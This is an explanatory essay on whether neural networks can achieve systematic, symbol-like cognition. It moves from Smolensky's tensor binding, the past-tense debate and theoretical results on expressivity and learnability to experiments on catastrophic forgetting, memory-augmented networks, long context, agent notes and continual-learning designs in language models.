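The network lacks variable binding, the temporary attachment of a value ("Mary") to a role ("the one who is loved"). The cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky found a way to do it with plain multiplication. In a simplified example that leaves out the verb, John is the pair of numbers (1, 0) and Mary is (0, 1), while the agent role is (1, 0) and the patient role is (0, 1). Adding the two word vectors gives (1, 0) + (0, 1) = (1, 1), which is the same whoever loves whom.

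To bind John to the agent role, we multiply each number in John's vector by each number in the role's vector, which gives a 2 × 2 matrix of products. We do the same for Mary and the patient role, then add the two matrices.

| Sentence | Sum of the word vectors | Sum of filler × role |
|---|---|---|
| John loves Mary | (1, 1) | top row (1, 0), bottom row (0, 1) |
| Mary loves John | (1, 1) | top row (0, 1), bottom row (1, 0) |

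The two matrices differ, and a network can recover the agent from each. Multiplying the "John loves Mary" matrix by the agent vector (1, 0) gives its left-hand column, (1, 0), which represents John. The same operation on the "Mary loves John" matrix gives (0, 1), which represents Mary.

In this example, every number in the grid stands for one person in one role, but the method also works when the patterns overlap. If the patient role is changed to (1, 1), the two roles share a unit. "John loves Mary" becomes a matrix with rows (1, 0) and (1, 1), and the agent vector now retrieves (1, 1), a blend of John and Mary that doesn't identify the agent. But the vector (1, −1) gives 1 when multiplied with the agent role and 0 with the patient role, so it removes Mary and retrieves (1, 0). Smolensky showed in *Analysis of distributed representation of constituent structure in connectionist systems*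 that exact recovery is always possible if each role has one filler and the role vectors are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. As a structure fills up and its roles stop being independent, the fillers gradually blur into each other, without a point at which the scheme suddenly fails.

One can also treat a whole clause as the filler of a larger role, which handles the case of John, Mary, Bill and Sally, but each level of nesting makes the representation larger. With 100 numbers for each filler and 10 for each role, a simple clause takes 1,000 numbers and a clause inside a clause takes 10,000.

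Smolensky (1990), in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, said that the work began as a response to Fodor and Pylyshyn, and that he did not want merely to implement a symbol system, which would make machines faster but just as brittle. He wanted the network to process the entire pattern at once under many soft constraints, so that the rules of grammar would describe its behaviour only approximately. Fodor (1997), in *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity (Continued)*, was not persuaded. His side holds that the parts of a thought must be present whenever the thought is, just as the word "John" is present whenever someone writes "John loves Mary". In the overlapping example, no part of the matrix is John, and John has to be calculated from the matrix.

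It is hard to see why that should matter much, since a network can do the calculation and use the result. A better reason for doubt is that a person chose the multiplication. Smolensky had shown that a network can hold structured thoughts, but not that it would come to do so unaided. He himself thought the learning rules of the time were too weak for a network to discover such representations on its own.

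### Whether symbol systems do any better

Step 3 also has a gap, which the philosopher Kenneth Aizawa exposed. *How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence* (Eponon, Batyrshin and colleagues, 2026) describes his counterexample. A machine has separate symbols for John, Mary, Jane and loving. Its program lets it write "John loves Mary", "John loves Jane" and "Mary loves Jane", but not the reverse of any of these. The machine builds complex symbols out of simple ones, and their meanings depend on their parts in the ordinary way. It still can't represent Mary loving John, so having parts is not enough for systematicity.

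A richer grammar doesn't help. If the grammar can put "not" in front of any sentence, a machine that has a sentence S will also have "not S", "not not S" and so on, but that doesn't give it "Mary loves John".

Fodor and Brian McLaughlin demanded that systematicity follow from a theory as a matter of natural law. Hadley doubted that any existing connectionist system could meet this standard, if the argument for it was correct. But symbol systems can't meet it either, as Aizawa's machine shows. Goodale and Mascarenhas fall back on a weaker and more sensible demand. A symbol system is systematic "by default", and someone who wants to give it gaps has to add restrictions that need some motive.

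That reply is reasonable, but it changes the meaning of "by default" to something like "in the simplest version", and what is simplest depends on the materials and method used to build the system. If some kind of network, trained on ordinary experience, could learn a general way of combining names and verbs more easily than it could learn each sentence separately, it would be systematic by default too. Children see the same people sometimes acting and sometimes being acted on, and could not feasibly memorise every case. For such a network, the explanation would lie in the learning and the data as well as the architecture, which is where one would expect a connectionist to look.

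Eponon and colleagues draw the opposite lesson. Following Aizawa, they compare such additions to the ones that Ptolemy's astronomy needed. Mercury and Venus never appear opposite the Sun. Ptolemy had to stipulate that their circles stay lined up with the Sun to account for this, but it follows necessarily if the planets orbit the Sun inside the Earth's orbit. On this view, each technique that makes today's networks more systematic is another such stipulation. The comparison fits a fix that an engineer adds by hand for one kind of failure, but it seems unfair to a general learning rule that nobody introduced to account for systematicity.

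### Verbs

Psychologists had been arguing about how children learn the past tense, where errors can be counted. Children seem to go through three stages. At first they use a few common verbs, mostly irregular, and get them right, saying "came", "went" and "took". Then they begin to add "-ed" to irregular verbs too, producing "comed" and even "camed", and if an experimenter teaches them an invented verb, "rick", they say "ricked". Over several years they return to the correct irregular forms while still using the regular ones. The middle stage had looked like excellent evidence that children learn a rule, because they don't hear adults say "comed".

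Rumelhart and McClelland, in *On Learning the Past Tenses of English Verbs*, proposed that behaviour can follow a rule that isn't stored anywhere, much as a honeycomb gets its regular shape from balls of wax pressing on one another. Their network connected every input unit directly to every output unit, with no hidden layer. The units stood for features of short runs of sounds. When an output unit was wrongly off, the learning procedure raised the weights from all active inputs by a small fixed amount, and when it was wrongly on, the procedure lowered them. No unit stood for a verb, a stem or "-ed", yet the network produced "broked" for a while and then stopped.

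Pinker and Prince criticized the model in detail in *On Language and Connectionism*. It represented each word as a set of overlapping triples of sounds, so it could not distinguish some words. In one Australian language, for example, "algal" and "algalgal" are different words made of the same triples (alg, lga and gal, plus the two ends). The network could learn rules that no human language has, such as saying each verb backwards, about as easily as the English rule. It produced "membled" as the past tense of "mail". The stage of errors came largely from the training schedule, which started with a handful of mostly irregular verbs and then suddenly added many regular ones, a shift that doesn't happen in parents' speech to children.

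Some of these faults were specific to one small network and its odd coding of sounds. Pinker and Prince blamed many of them on connectionism itself, but they were arguing against what they called eliminative connectionism, the view that rules only roughly summarize what a network does. They did not object to the idea that networks are the hardware on which rules run. They also allowed for a position in between, in which networks would lead psychologists to symbols and rules quite different from the ones they had assumed.

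Connectionists had evidence too. According to McClelland and Patterson, a true rule should appear suddenly in a child's speech and apply to every verb alike, whatever its sound or meaning. A network should instead learn gradually and be sensitive to both sound and meaning, which they argued is what observers find. Looking back after 25 years, Seidenberg and Plaut (2012) wrote that it was "not clear who 'won' the debate", although it had turned researchers' attention to the statistics of the language that people hear. An unresolved debate about the English past tense provides little evidence about general cognition either way.

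### Copying a number

Forming the regular past tense is mostly copying, because the speaker repeats the verb, whatever it is, and adds an ending. In *The Algebraic Mind* (2001), Gary Marcus reduced the problem to copying alone. When people are shown that 0010 goes with 0010, 1000 with 1000 and 1010 with 1010, and are then asked what goes with 1111, almost all of them answer 1111. A standard network trained only on numbers ending in 0 outputs 1110.

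The reason is that the learning rule doesn't correct a connection that carries no signal. In these examples the last input unit is always at 0, so the weights leading out of it keep their random starting values. The last output unit, whose right answer is always 0, learns to stay off. The other output units learn to copy a 1, but this doesn't help the last one, because it has its own weights. The network therefore learns four separate facts about four digits, whereas people appear to learn a rule about a variable, "for every x, the answer is x".

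Marcus made the same sort of complaint about a network of Jeffrey Elman's. It had learned to make verbs agree with their nouns across intervening clauses in a language of 23 words, but Marcus held that it could not extend this to new words. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes a reply by Steven Phillips that symbol systems are no better off here. (A symbol system too has to find out somehow that a new word is a noun.)

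The digits example is a good one, but it applies only to some network designs. "Copy the first three digits and write 0" fits all the training examples as well as "copy the number" does, so the network's answer is consistent with the data. The network generalizes differently from us, and how it generalizes depends on its wiring. If a single unit carries the whole number, or if the same weights serve every digit, as a convolutional network uses the same weights in every part of a picture, then what the network learns about a 1 in one place carries over to all the others. Marcus knew that some networks can copy anything, and he concluded that successful models would contain operations on variables. His opponents needed to find designs in which training produces such operations.

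In *What AI Can Tell Us About Intelligence*, Browning and LeCun agree with Marcus that human-like AI has to manipulate symbols, but they argue that a network can learn to do this without having it built in. Marcus would attach a hand-made symbol module to a network. They reply that such a module would force all reasoning through a bottleneck, and that researchers have tried hybrids since the 1980s without great success. They also disagree with Marcus about where human symbols come from. Marcus thinks symbols are innate and that words and numerals derive from them. Browning and LeCun think symbols are a cultural invention for communication, like maps and rituals, and that people learn to use them with general, non-symbolic abilities. On this view, mental arithmetic would be an imitation of arithmetic on paper.

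This history is possible, and it would make the ability to manipulate symbols something else learned from examples. It doesn't support the extreme hypothesis and wasn't meant to. Browning and LeCun listed the idea of building human-like intelligence "just by scaling up" among the silliest bits of hype.

### What a network can express

People on both sides of the debate overstate what theorems about neural networks show. It helps to distinguish theorems about what a network could do with the right weights from theorems about whether training would find those weights.

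The most famous result is universal approximation, which George Cybenko proved in 1989, as did Kurt Hornik and two colleagues. For any continuous function on a bounded range of inputs, and any tolerance, some network with one hidden layer stays within that tolerance of the function over the whole range. Later work showed that almost any activation function will do, as long as it is not a polynomial. With one input, the idea is that subtracting one steep S-shaped unit from another makes a bump that is high over a short stretch and near zero elsewhere, and enough bumps of the right heights can trace any curve.

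Each of the conditions matters.

- The theorem does not limit the number of units. Dividing each input into 10 stretches takes 10 bumps for one input and 100 for two. For an image of 64 × 64 pixels, which has 4,096 inputs, it would take 10⁴⁰⁹⁶. Deep networks can often do far better, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.
- It covers only a bounded range. A layer of S-shaped units can copy every number between 0 and 1 as accurately as one likes, but its output levels off further out, so it can't copy a million. Other units can: max(0, x) − max(0, −x) equals x for every number there is.
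- It gives no procedure for finding the weights.

If anything, the theorem makes Marcus's problem worse, because a network that can approximate any function can also approximate the function "copy the first three digits and write 0".

A function from inputs to outputs also differs from a computation that can run for as long as it needs to. Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that networks "cannot, by their very nature, support an expandable memory". Lengthening a Turing machine's tape leaves its program unchanged, but adding units to a network changes the network. People seem more like the Turing machine, since pencil and paper let them do longer sums without learning anything new about addition.

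Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag proved in the early 1990s that a recurrent network, one whose units feed back into each other, can simulate any Turing machine using a fixed number of units. The network stores the tape in the digits of a single number, s, which starts at 0. Storing a 0 changes s to s/4 + 1/4, and storing a 1 changes it to s/4 + 3/4. Storing a 1 and then a 0 gives 0.75 and then 0.4375. The network reads the latest symbol by calculating 4s − 2, with results below 0 counted as 0 and results above 1 counted as 1. In this example the result is −0.25, so the symbol is 0. The network removes this 0 by calculating 4s − 1, which returns s to 0.75. Reading again gives 4 × 0.75 − 2 = 1. Units that add, multiply by fixed weights and cut off their output at 0 and 1 can do all of this.

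Storing symbols in a number works only if the number can have as many digits as the computation needs. At two binary digits per symbol, a 32-bit number has room for 16 symbols. With fixed precision and a fixed number of units, a network has a finite number of states, like a laptop or a brain. Fodor and Pylyshyn were therefore right about a sealed network of fixed size, but not about a network with an external store it can read and write, since that store can be made as large as needed. The theorem doesn't show how to learn a useful program for that store.

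### Fixed depth and written steps

Current language models are transformers, in which each position in a text draws on earlier positions using learned weights. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it does the same number of sequential steps to produce each word, whether the question is easy or hard.

Suppose there are five cups with a different object under each, and the task is to work out where the objects end up after a long list of rearrangements. Combining neighbouring rearrangements in pairs, all at the same time, halves the list each round, so a thousand rearrangements take ten rounds and a million take 20. If there is no faster method, a network with a fixed number of layers will fail on a long enough list.

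William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal turned this sort of intuition into a theorem in 2023. They considered transformers whose internal numbers have a precision that grows with the logarithm of the input's length, which is generous compared with real transformers. They proved that a circuit of simple gates can do anything such a transformer can do in one pass, using a fixed number of layers and a number of gates that grows no faster than a polynomial in the input's length. If a standard conjecture in complexity theory is right, no such circuit can solve the cups problem at every length.

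The limit applies to a single pass. If the model can write down where the objects are after each instruction and then read what it has written, each step is trivial, and a small transformer can handle a list of any length that fits in its input. Merrill and Sabharwal later showed how a transformer's power grows with the number of steps it writes. A number of steps logarithmic in the input's length adds little, but with a polynomial number, transformers can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time, under somewhat idealised assumptions about how they attend to the text.

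This fits rather well with the idea that people learned to reason by using symbols outside their heads. It also weakens the common argument that a language model can't carry out long reasoning because a transformer has a fixed depth. That argument holds only if the model has to answer at once. But the theorem shows only that some weights would produce the right steps. A model that writes a wrong arrangement of the cups at step 40 will carry the error into later steps.

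### A policy with a memory

Gashler, Kindle and Smith (2015) make the argument closest to the augmented hypothesis. In *A Minimal Architecture for General Cognition*, they ask how little machinery an agent needs. The simplest candidate maps what the agent sees now to what it does now. Even a perfect mapping of this kind can't be enough, because two situations that call for different actions may look the same. For example, someone facing two closed drawers needs to remember which one the keys went into.

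An agent with a memory can store its beliefs as a list of numbers. One network updates the beliefs after each observation, and another, the policy, turns them into actions. If the list is long enough to describe any state of the world, and each network can approximate any function, then the agent can update its beliefs and act on them as well as any other agent could. Gashler and colleagues conclude that a memory and a policy are sufficient in theory for general cognition.

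The conclusion follows, more or less, but it is cheap. An infinitely long table of what to do after every possible history would be sufficient in the same sense. Gashler and colleagues were well aware of this and went on to say that their agent would be very hard to train. A teacher would have to supply the right action for every region of the space of beliefs, and the pupil could never surpass the teacher. (The second point holds for an agent that learns by copying. One that learns from rewards can get past its teacher.)

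Their remedy was to split the agent into parts. One part learns without labels to predict the next observation from current beliefs and the next action, and its prediction errors measure how well it is doing. Another part estimates how desirable a state is, and only this part needs a human teacher. A planner then tries out sequences of actions on the predictive model, generates new plans from the better ones, and carries out the first action of the best plan. Like the augmented hypothesis, this proposal includes memory and unsupervised learning, but it adds planning and a source of goals. These additions serve only to help with training, since in theory the agent could do without them.

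### What training will find

A network may be able to express far more than it will learn. Suppose there are 50 switches, and a light is on when an odd number of the switches in some secret group are on. With two switches in the group, this is the either-but-not-both problem that the perceptron could not solve. A network with one hidden layer can express any such rule. One hidden unit turns on when at least one switch in the group is on, another when at least two are, and so on, and the output unit alternately adds and subtracts their values. With three switches in the group on, the output is 1 − 1 + 1 = 1, and with four it is 0.

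Learning the secret group from random examples, however, is hard for gradient descent. There are 2⁵⁰ possible groups, about a million billion, and a guess that is wrong about a single switch predicts the light no better than a coin flip. Gradient descent works by small improvements, and here almost none are available until the answer is nearly complete. Shai Shalev-Shwartz and two colleagues proved in 2017 that gradient methods get essentially no useful signal from this problem as the number of switches grows. School algebra, done with odd and even in place of ordinary numbers, finds the group from little more than 50 examples, so the problem is not hard in itself.

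Written steps increase what a network can learn as well as what it can express. Noam Wies and two colleagues proved in 2022 that a network can learn what it could not learn from final answers alone if the training examples also give the running answer after each switch in the group. Each step is then a problem with only two switches. However, somebody has to know the steps to write them into the examples.

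Iris van Rooij and colleagues go much further in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), arguing that nobody can feasibly create human-like cognition by learning from data. They imagine an engineer who has perfect records of how people respond in various situations and can use any learning method that anyone could invent. The engineer must produce, with a reasonable chance of success, a program of limited size that picks a human-like response slightly more often than chance would. They prove that a method which always did this in a feasible amount of time could also be used to solve NP-complete problems, for which almost all computer scientists believe no feasible method exists. As the situations get more complex, the task would soon require more computation than any computer could perform.

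In a reply the same year, Michael Guerzhoy, whose course slides set out the timing argument for deep learning, said that the proof depends on an unjustified assumption about the data. The proof shows that no method succeeds on every set of responses that a short enough program could produce, including sets as awkward as the switches. Human behaviour is one particular case. To show that it is among the hard ones, somebody would have to define "human-like" precisely and take into account what a given method learns easily.

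That seems right, and there is a precedent. Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest proved in the late 1980s that deciding whether a network of three threshold units can fit a given set of examples is NP-complete. By the reasoning of van Rooij and colleagues, training anything larger would not have been worth attempting. In practice, the data people care about are not the worst case, and networks with many more units than they need are easier to train than small ones.

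Guerzhoy's reply rebuts a proof of impossibility but doesn't prove that the task is possible. Some part of human thought may be like the switches, where a learner gets no sign of progress until it has the whole answer. Evolution might have found that part by other means over a very long time, and van Rooij and colleagues can fairly say that brains did not arise by fitting records of what people do. General cognition also doesn't require matching human responses, since a machine could learn from whether its bridges stand up. A similar proof would no doubt cover a broad enough class of engineering problems, but the same reply would apply to it.

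## Experiments that give networks a memory

In theory, a network that can read and write to an external memory can run any program. Researchers who tried to build one faced the more basic problem that a network tended to lose what it had learned as soon as it was trained on something new.

### Catastrophic forgetting

In 1989 the psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen taught a small network to add, in roughly the order a child would learn. They started with the 17 single-digit sums that contain a one, and the network learned all of them. Then they trained it on the 17 sums that contain a two. After one pass through these, it could no longer do the ones, and its output often matched some wrong number better than the right one. At first it did worse even on 1 + 2 and 2 + 1, which were in both sets.

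People forget too, but much less drastically. In a 1959 experiment, people learned to pair nonsense syllables with adjectives, then learned different adjectives for the same syllables. Once they knew the new pairs, they could still recall about half of the old ones. McCloskey and Cohen gave a network a similar task, and it lost the old pairs completely while it was still far from learning the new ones.

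A single unit with three inputs can show the cause. Suppose the inputs stand for "sings", "has feathers" and "swims", and the output should be 1 for a bird that flies and −1 for a bird that doesn't. A robin sings and has feathers. If the weights start at zero, training on robins alone makes them 0.5, 0.5 and 0, so the output for a robin is 1, which is correct. A penguin has feathers and swims, so its output is 0.5. Training on penguins until their output is −1 lowers the weights for feathers and swimming by 0.75 each, to −0.25 and −0.75. But robins have feathers too, so their output falls to 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25.

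The unit can get both birds right, with weights of 1, 0 and −1. Gradient descent approaches these weights if training alternates between the birds. After another round of robins and then penguins, the unit's output for a robin is 0.81, and after one more it is 0.95, while the weight for feathers shrinks towards zero. The damage therefore comes from learning the two birds one after the other instead of alternating between them.

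In life, examples don't usually come in a convenient order. Van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi (2024) note in *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* that continual learning comes naturally to the brain but is very hard for artificial networks.

### Why a brain might need two learners

In 1995 James McClelland, Bruce McNaughton and Randall O'Reilly proposed the theory of complementary learning systems, which holds that the brain's hippocampus stores events at once and replays them to the cortex, which learns more slowly. Hassabis and colleagues later took up this idea.

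McClelland and colleagues took a network already trained on facts about several animals and plants and taught it about penguins. When they trained it on penguins alone, it learned quickly, but this damaged what it had learned about the other animals. When they mixed penguins with the old examples, it learned more slowly, with very little damage. People don't see familiar animals again each time they encounter a new one, so the brain needs somewhere to store the new memory until it can mix it with older ones.

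The hippocampus can learn fast because few of its neurons respond to any one event. If each event activates 300 out of 1,000 units at random, two events share 90 units on average, or 30% of those active. If each activates only 10, they share 0.1 units on average, or 1%, so storing one hardly disturbs the other. But such a store is bad at detecting what events have in common, which, according to the theory, the cortex does instead.

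Some of the evidence comes from Henry Molaison, whose surgeon removed much of his hippocampus on both sides in 1953 to treat his epilepsy. Afterwards he could not form new memories of events, but he kept his general knowledge and many older memories. In rats, hippocampal cells that fire together while the animal explores tend to fire together again when it sleeps.

Replay works in artificial networks too. In 2019 van de Ven and Andreas Tolias trained networks on handwritten digits two at a time, first 0 and 1, then 2 and 3, and so on, then tested whether they could tell all ten apart. An unprotected network got about 20% right, the score it would get by labelling every image an 8 or a 9. Methods that slow down changes to important weights did no better. A network that also trained on imitations of the earlier digits, generated by a second network, got about 91%. However, replay takes more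 computation as the amount of earlier learning grows, and this experiment covered only ten digits.

Researchers first saw forgetting in toy models more than 35 years ago, and according to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, it is just as inevitable in large language models. Companies mostly avoid it by freezing a model's weights after training and before release. For such a model to learn anything after release, the new knowledge has to be stored somewhere other than the weights.

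### Networks that read and write

In 2014 Alex Graves, Greg Wayne and Ivo Danihelka of DeepMind connected a network to a table of numbers and called the result a neural Turing machine. Each row of the table is a memory slot. At every step, the machine does the following:

1. The network takes in the new input, along with whatever it read from memory on the previous step.
2. It produces a key, which is a list of numbers describing what to look for, and a sharpness, β.
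3. The machine compares the key with every slot. The similarity K is 1 if the two lists point in the same direction and 0 if they have nothing in common. Slot i then gets the weight wᵢ = exp(βKᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(βKⱼ), so the weights add up to 1.
4. The network can keep these weights, return to the ones from the previous step, or shift either set along to neighbouring slots. Shifting lets it go through the memory in order.
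5. To read, the machine averages all the slots using the weights.
6. To write, it partly erases each slot and adds new content, in both cases in proportion to the slot's weight.

Suppose three slots have similarities of 1, 0.5 and 0 to the key. At a sharpness of 1, the exponentials are 2.72, 1.65 and 1. Dividing each by their sum gives weights of about 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19, so the machine reads a mix of all three slots. At a sharpness of 5, the exponentials are 148.4, 12.2 and 1, and the weights are about 0.92, 0.08 and 0.01, so the machine reads almost entirely from the best match.

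A neural Turing machine deliberately blurs each read across many memory locations, so a small change to the lookup key makes a small change to what comes back. Backpropagation can therefore calculate how every weight in the network should change, including those that determine what to store and where to look for it. This wouldn't work with an ordinary computer's memory, where each read uses exactly one address, because an address can't be made slightly more correct.

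In one test, Graves and colleagues trained the machine to read a sequence of up to 20 random eight-bit patterns and then repeat it. It then copied sequences of 50 with very few mistakes. In a sequence of 120, it repeated one pattern, which shifted all the later ones back by one place. The LSTM, a recurrent network with gates that help it hold on to information, did much worse on sequences longer than 20. Graves and colleagues found that the machine had learned a simple program that stores each pattern in the next memory slot, then goes back to the start and reads the slots in order.

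This answers only half of Marcus's complaint about copying. The machine generalised to longer sequences, which means it applied one procedure repeatedly. But Marcus's network failed because one of its inputs was never on during training, and the machine's training didn't test that case because random patterns switch every input on and off many times.

The differentiable neural computer, which Graves and a larger DeepMind team published in 2016, also keeps track of which memory slots are free and the order in which it filled them. After training on random networks of connected points, it could follow a route through them, and could then do the same on a map of the London Underground. It reached 98.8% accuracy on the last and hardest lesson of its training, while the best LSTM reached 37% on the first lesson and never got past it. On 20 kinds of question about very short stories, such as where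 someone left a football, the differentiable neural computer was wrong 3.8% of the time, compared with 7.5% for the previous best system trained on all 20 together.

Training can find small programs that use a memory, which the theorems could not show. But the designers supplied the lookup, the shift and the list of free slots, so they had already worked out much of what a memory has to do. The machines were also slow and hard to train, and nobody got them to do anything nearly as varied as holding a conversation.

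### Remembering what paid off

Atari games were another early test. DeepMind's 2015 Atari network trained on about 38 days' worth of play for each game, partly because one lucky move changes the weights only slightly.

In 2016, Charles Blundell and colleagues tried a shortcut they called episodic control, which lets a single success affect what the player does next. For each possible action, the player keeps a table of screens it has seen and the highest total reward it has earned after taking that action there. When it sees a new screen, it looks up the most similar ones. If going left from these led to 40, 50 and 60 points, and going right led to 10, 20 and 30, the averages are 50 and 20, so it goes left.

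A 2017 version, neural episodic control, also learned which screens to treat as similar. Scores were scaled so that random play earned 0 and a human tester earned 100. After 10 million frames, or about 46 hours of play, its median score across 57 games was about 55, compared with about 16 for the standard network. But by 40 million frames, an improved network without a table had overtaken it, 89 to 83. Memory had made learning faster but hadn't raised the level it eventually reached. A table of past successes also works best when situations recur, as they do in Atari games.

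### How attention became a memory

Researchers added attention to translation networks in 2014, and it eventually made most of this machinery unnecessary. A transformer computes a key and some content for each word or piece of a word (a "token") in its input. It looks up earlier tokens by their keys, which is essentially how a neural Turing machine reads its memory. Unlike a neural Turing machine, it stores every token without overwriting any, so it doesn't have to learn where to write.

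The consequences became clear in 2020 with GPT-3, an OpenAI language model. Its developers told it that to "farduddle" means to jump up and down really fast, and it then used the word correctly in a sentence. This is in-context learning, in which a model uses information or examples in its input to do something new while its weights stay the same. It avoids the Segway problem because one exposure is enough, and it can't cause catastrophic forgetting because it doesn't overwrite any weights.

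Attention also retains nothing between conversations. As *What are the real problems of continual learning?* explains, a language model can't recall an earlier conversation unless the system saved notes about it. It's a little surprising that attention, the most useful memory in AI, began as a translation aid and not as one of the designs modelled on the hippocampus. Its success partly supports the augmented hypothesis, because memory mattered a great deal, but advocates of that hypothesis had expected to add memory as a separate part.

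### Longer inputs

The most direct way to extend this memory is to give the model longer inputs. In August 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said that "Models learn within the context" and suggested training them specifically to do so. If a job produces 30,000 tokens of reading and writing a day, an input of 15 million tokens would cover 500 days, long enough to become good at most jobs. Epoch AI's *The huge potential implications of long context inference* gives Gemini 2.5 Pro's limit as a million tokens, about ten times the length of the first Harry Potter book, and describes hypothetical inputs of 10 billion tokens.

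One obstacle is the amount of computation that long inputs require. A standard transformer compares each token with all the earlier ones, so an input 10,000 times as long needs about 100 million times as many comparisons. Designs that skip most comparisons need less computation, but they may skip a relevant one.

Models also don't use everything in their input. In 2023 Nelson Liu and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 a question and 20 documents, one of which contained the answer. The model was right about 76% of the time when that document came first and 54% when it was in the middle, slightly below the 56% it got with no documents.

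LongMemEval, a benchmark that Di Wu and colleagues presented in 2025, asks 500 questions about long histories of chats between a user and an assistant. Some require information from several chats, and others require noticing that the user's circumstances have changed. OpenAI's GPT-4o answered about 87% of the questions correctly when given only the relevant chats, and about 61% when given the whole history of about 115,000 tokens. It could answer most of the questions, but had trouble finding the right passages in the full history.

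Both results come from models that are now old. Hendrycks and colleagues already gave GPT-5 full marks for reading long documents in their tests, but they regard long inputs as a substitute for memory that takes a lot of computation and fails when a task needs days or weeks of accumulated experience.

### Stored notes

A model that keeps notes doesn't have to reread everything. A program around the model saves text to a file or database, searches it later and puts the relevant passages into the input. Often the program turns the question and each passage into lists of numbers, then picks the passages whose lists are most similar to the question's. This is the same lookup as in step 3, except that the slots hold readable text and there can be any number of them.

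Research on such systems grew rapidly in 2025. *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) covered 218 papers from three years and found that developers increasingly use reinforcement learning to train models to manage their own notes. Reece (2026), a software developer, agreed with the technology writer Ben Thompson that AGI has to learn continuously, but called the memory of language models "almost indistinguishable from learning". His coding assistant had built up 7 megabytes of notes, or over a million words at six characters a word.

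The clearest measurement of how much memory matters comes from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of small turn-based video games from the organisation ARC Prize. The games come without instructions, so the player has to work out both the rules and the goal. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares two ways of running the same model. In one, Astra carries forward only the notes it writes. In the other, it also keeps its hidden reasoning from earlier moves, and the system condenses the history when it gets long.

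| Reasoning effort | Score with its own notes | Score with reasoning kept |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |

Astra's notes were by no means sloppy. It invented a compact algebraic shorthand for positions, rules and plans. Even so, something important was missing from them, and keeping the reasoning also made the maximum-effort run about a third cheaper. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* describes a similar discovery about an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The test program threw away the model's private reasoning after every move and hid older moves as the game went on, so the model had to work out the game afresh each time. Changing both settings tripled its score. (OpenAI changed them together, and the tripling alone doesn't show how much each contributed.)

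With its reasoning kept, Astra at maximum effort needed fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels. So a network with frozen weights can learn an unfamiliar game from less experience than a typical person needs. This challenges the view that learning requires changing weights. But the games have fixed rules, and the comparison tests memory within a single game, not whether the model would be better at its hundredth game than at its first.

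Systems have done worse on tests of longer-lasting memory. MemoryAgentBench, which Yuanzhe Hu, Yu Wang and Julian McAuley introduced in 2025, gives a system information piece by piece, as in a series of conversations. In one task, later facts replace earlier ones. If Ana worked in Oslo and now works in Lima, the system should answer "Lima". GPT-4o got about 60% of such questions right. When the question required a chain of updated facts, such as which country Ana's employer pays tax in, every system scored below 10%. The task shows that updating facts and combining them is harder than storing them, though newer models would surely do better.

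*Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) calls one such failure functional forgetting. The old note is still in the store, but the search no longer finds it because so many others match the question better. Storing notes thus removes catastrophic forgetting but creates a retrieval problem. Summaries can also lose details permanently, and outdated notes can mislead the agent.

### Weights that change during use

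Some researchers prefer to have the network itself learn. Titans, a design that Ali Behrouz and colleagues at Google published at the turn of 2025, uses a small network as memory and keeps training it while the system reads. The memory predicts each token's content from its key, and the size of the correction it needs measures how surprising the token is. The system then updates the memory's weights by gradient descent, so surprising tokens change them more. Some of the surprise carries over to the next few tokens, since what follows a surprise often matters too. A separate control lets old content fade.

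Titans models handled inputs of more than two million tokens. On BABILong, a test that scatters the facts needed for an answer through a very long text, a small Titans model trained for the task beat much larger models, including GPT-4. The result is impressive for a model of that size, but it tests memory within one long text. The design doesn't by itself provide a way to transfer what a Titans model learns in the small network that serves as its memory to the rest of the model.

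In 2025 Behrouz and colleagues generalised the idea as nested learning, which treats a model as a set of learning processes that run at different speeds. In their test model, Hope, some parts update after every few tokens and others only after many, so that a fast part can change without disturbing a slow one. This resembles complementary learning systems, but with a range of speeds instead of two. With 1.3 billion parameters, Hope averaged about 57% on a set of language and common-sense tests, against 52% for a comparable transformer and just under 57% for Titans. The design is therefore at least competitive at a modest size, though these tests don't measure whether it can learn on the job for a year.

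Continual backpropagation deals with a different problem. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez Garcia and colleagues found that a network trained on one task after another gradually loses its ability to learn anything new. They trained networks on a long series of tasks, each requiring the network to distinguish two kinds of ImageNet photograph. In an early version of the work, accuracy on new tasks fell from 89% early in the series to 77% on the 2,000th task, about the same as a network with no hidden layers. Amii, the Alberta research institute where several of the team worked, says that such a network can't even relearn what it has forgotten.

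Dohare and colleagues' remedy is to keep resetting a small fraction of the least-used units to random weights, so the network always has fresh units to learn with. Networks treated this way went on learning indefinitely, both on the photographs and in reinforcement learning. They concluded that lasting learning requires a random component in addition to gradient descent.

### A score of zero

This bears on the best-known measurement of memory in language models. In October 2025, Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-4 and GPT-5 a score of zero for long-term memory storage. Their tests are easy for people. In one, the system is introduced to some cartoon aliens and must name them after 48 hours' worth of other experience. In another, a user asks it to always use the Oxford comma and checks a week later whether it still does. Associations like these count for four of the ten points, the gist of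 stories and events for three, and exact recall for three. The tester must start a new session and switch off external tools.

Under these rules, a model with frozen weights, an empty input and no tools was certain to score zero because it has nowhere to store information about the aliens. The score correctly reflects how the models work, more than anything the tests discovered, and any later model with frozen weights would get the same score. In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues' website still listed scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. In September, AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) noted that nobody had directly evaluated GPT-6 Astra on some of the proposed dimensions of general intelligence.

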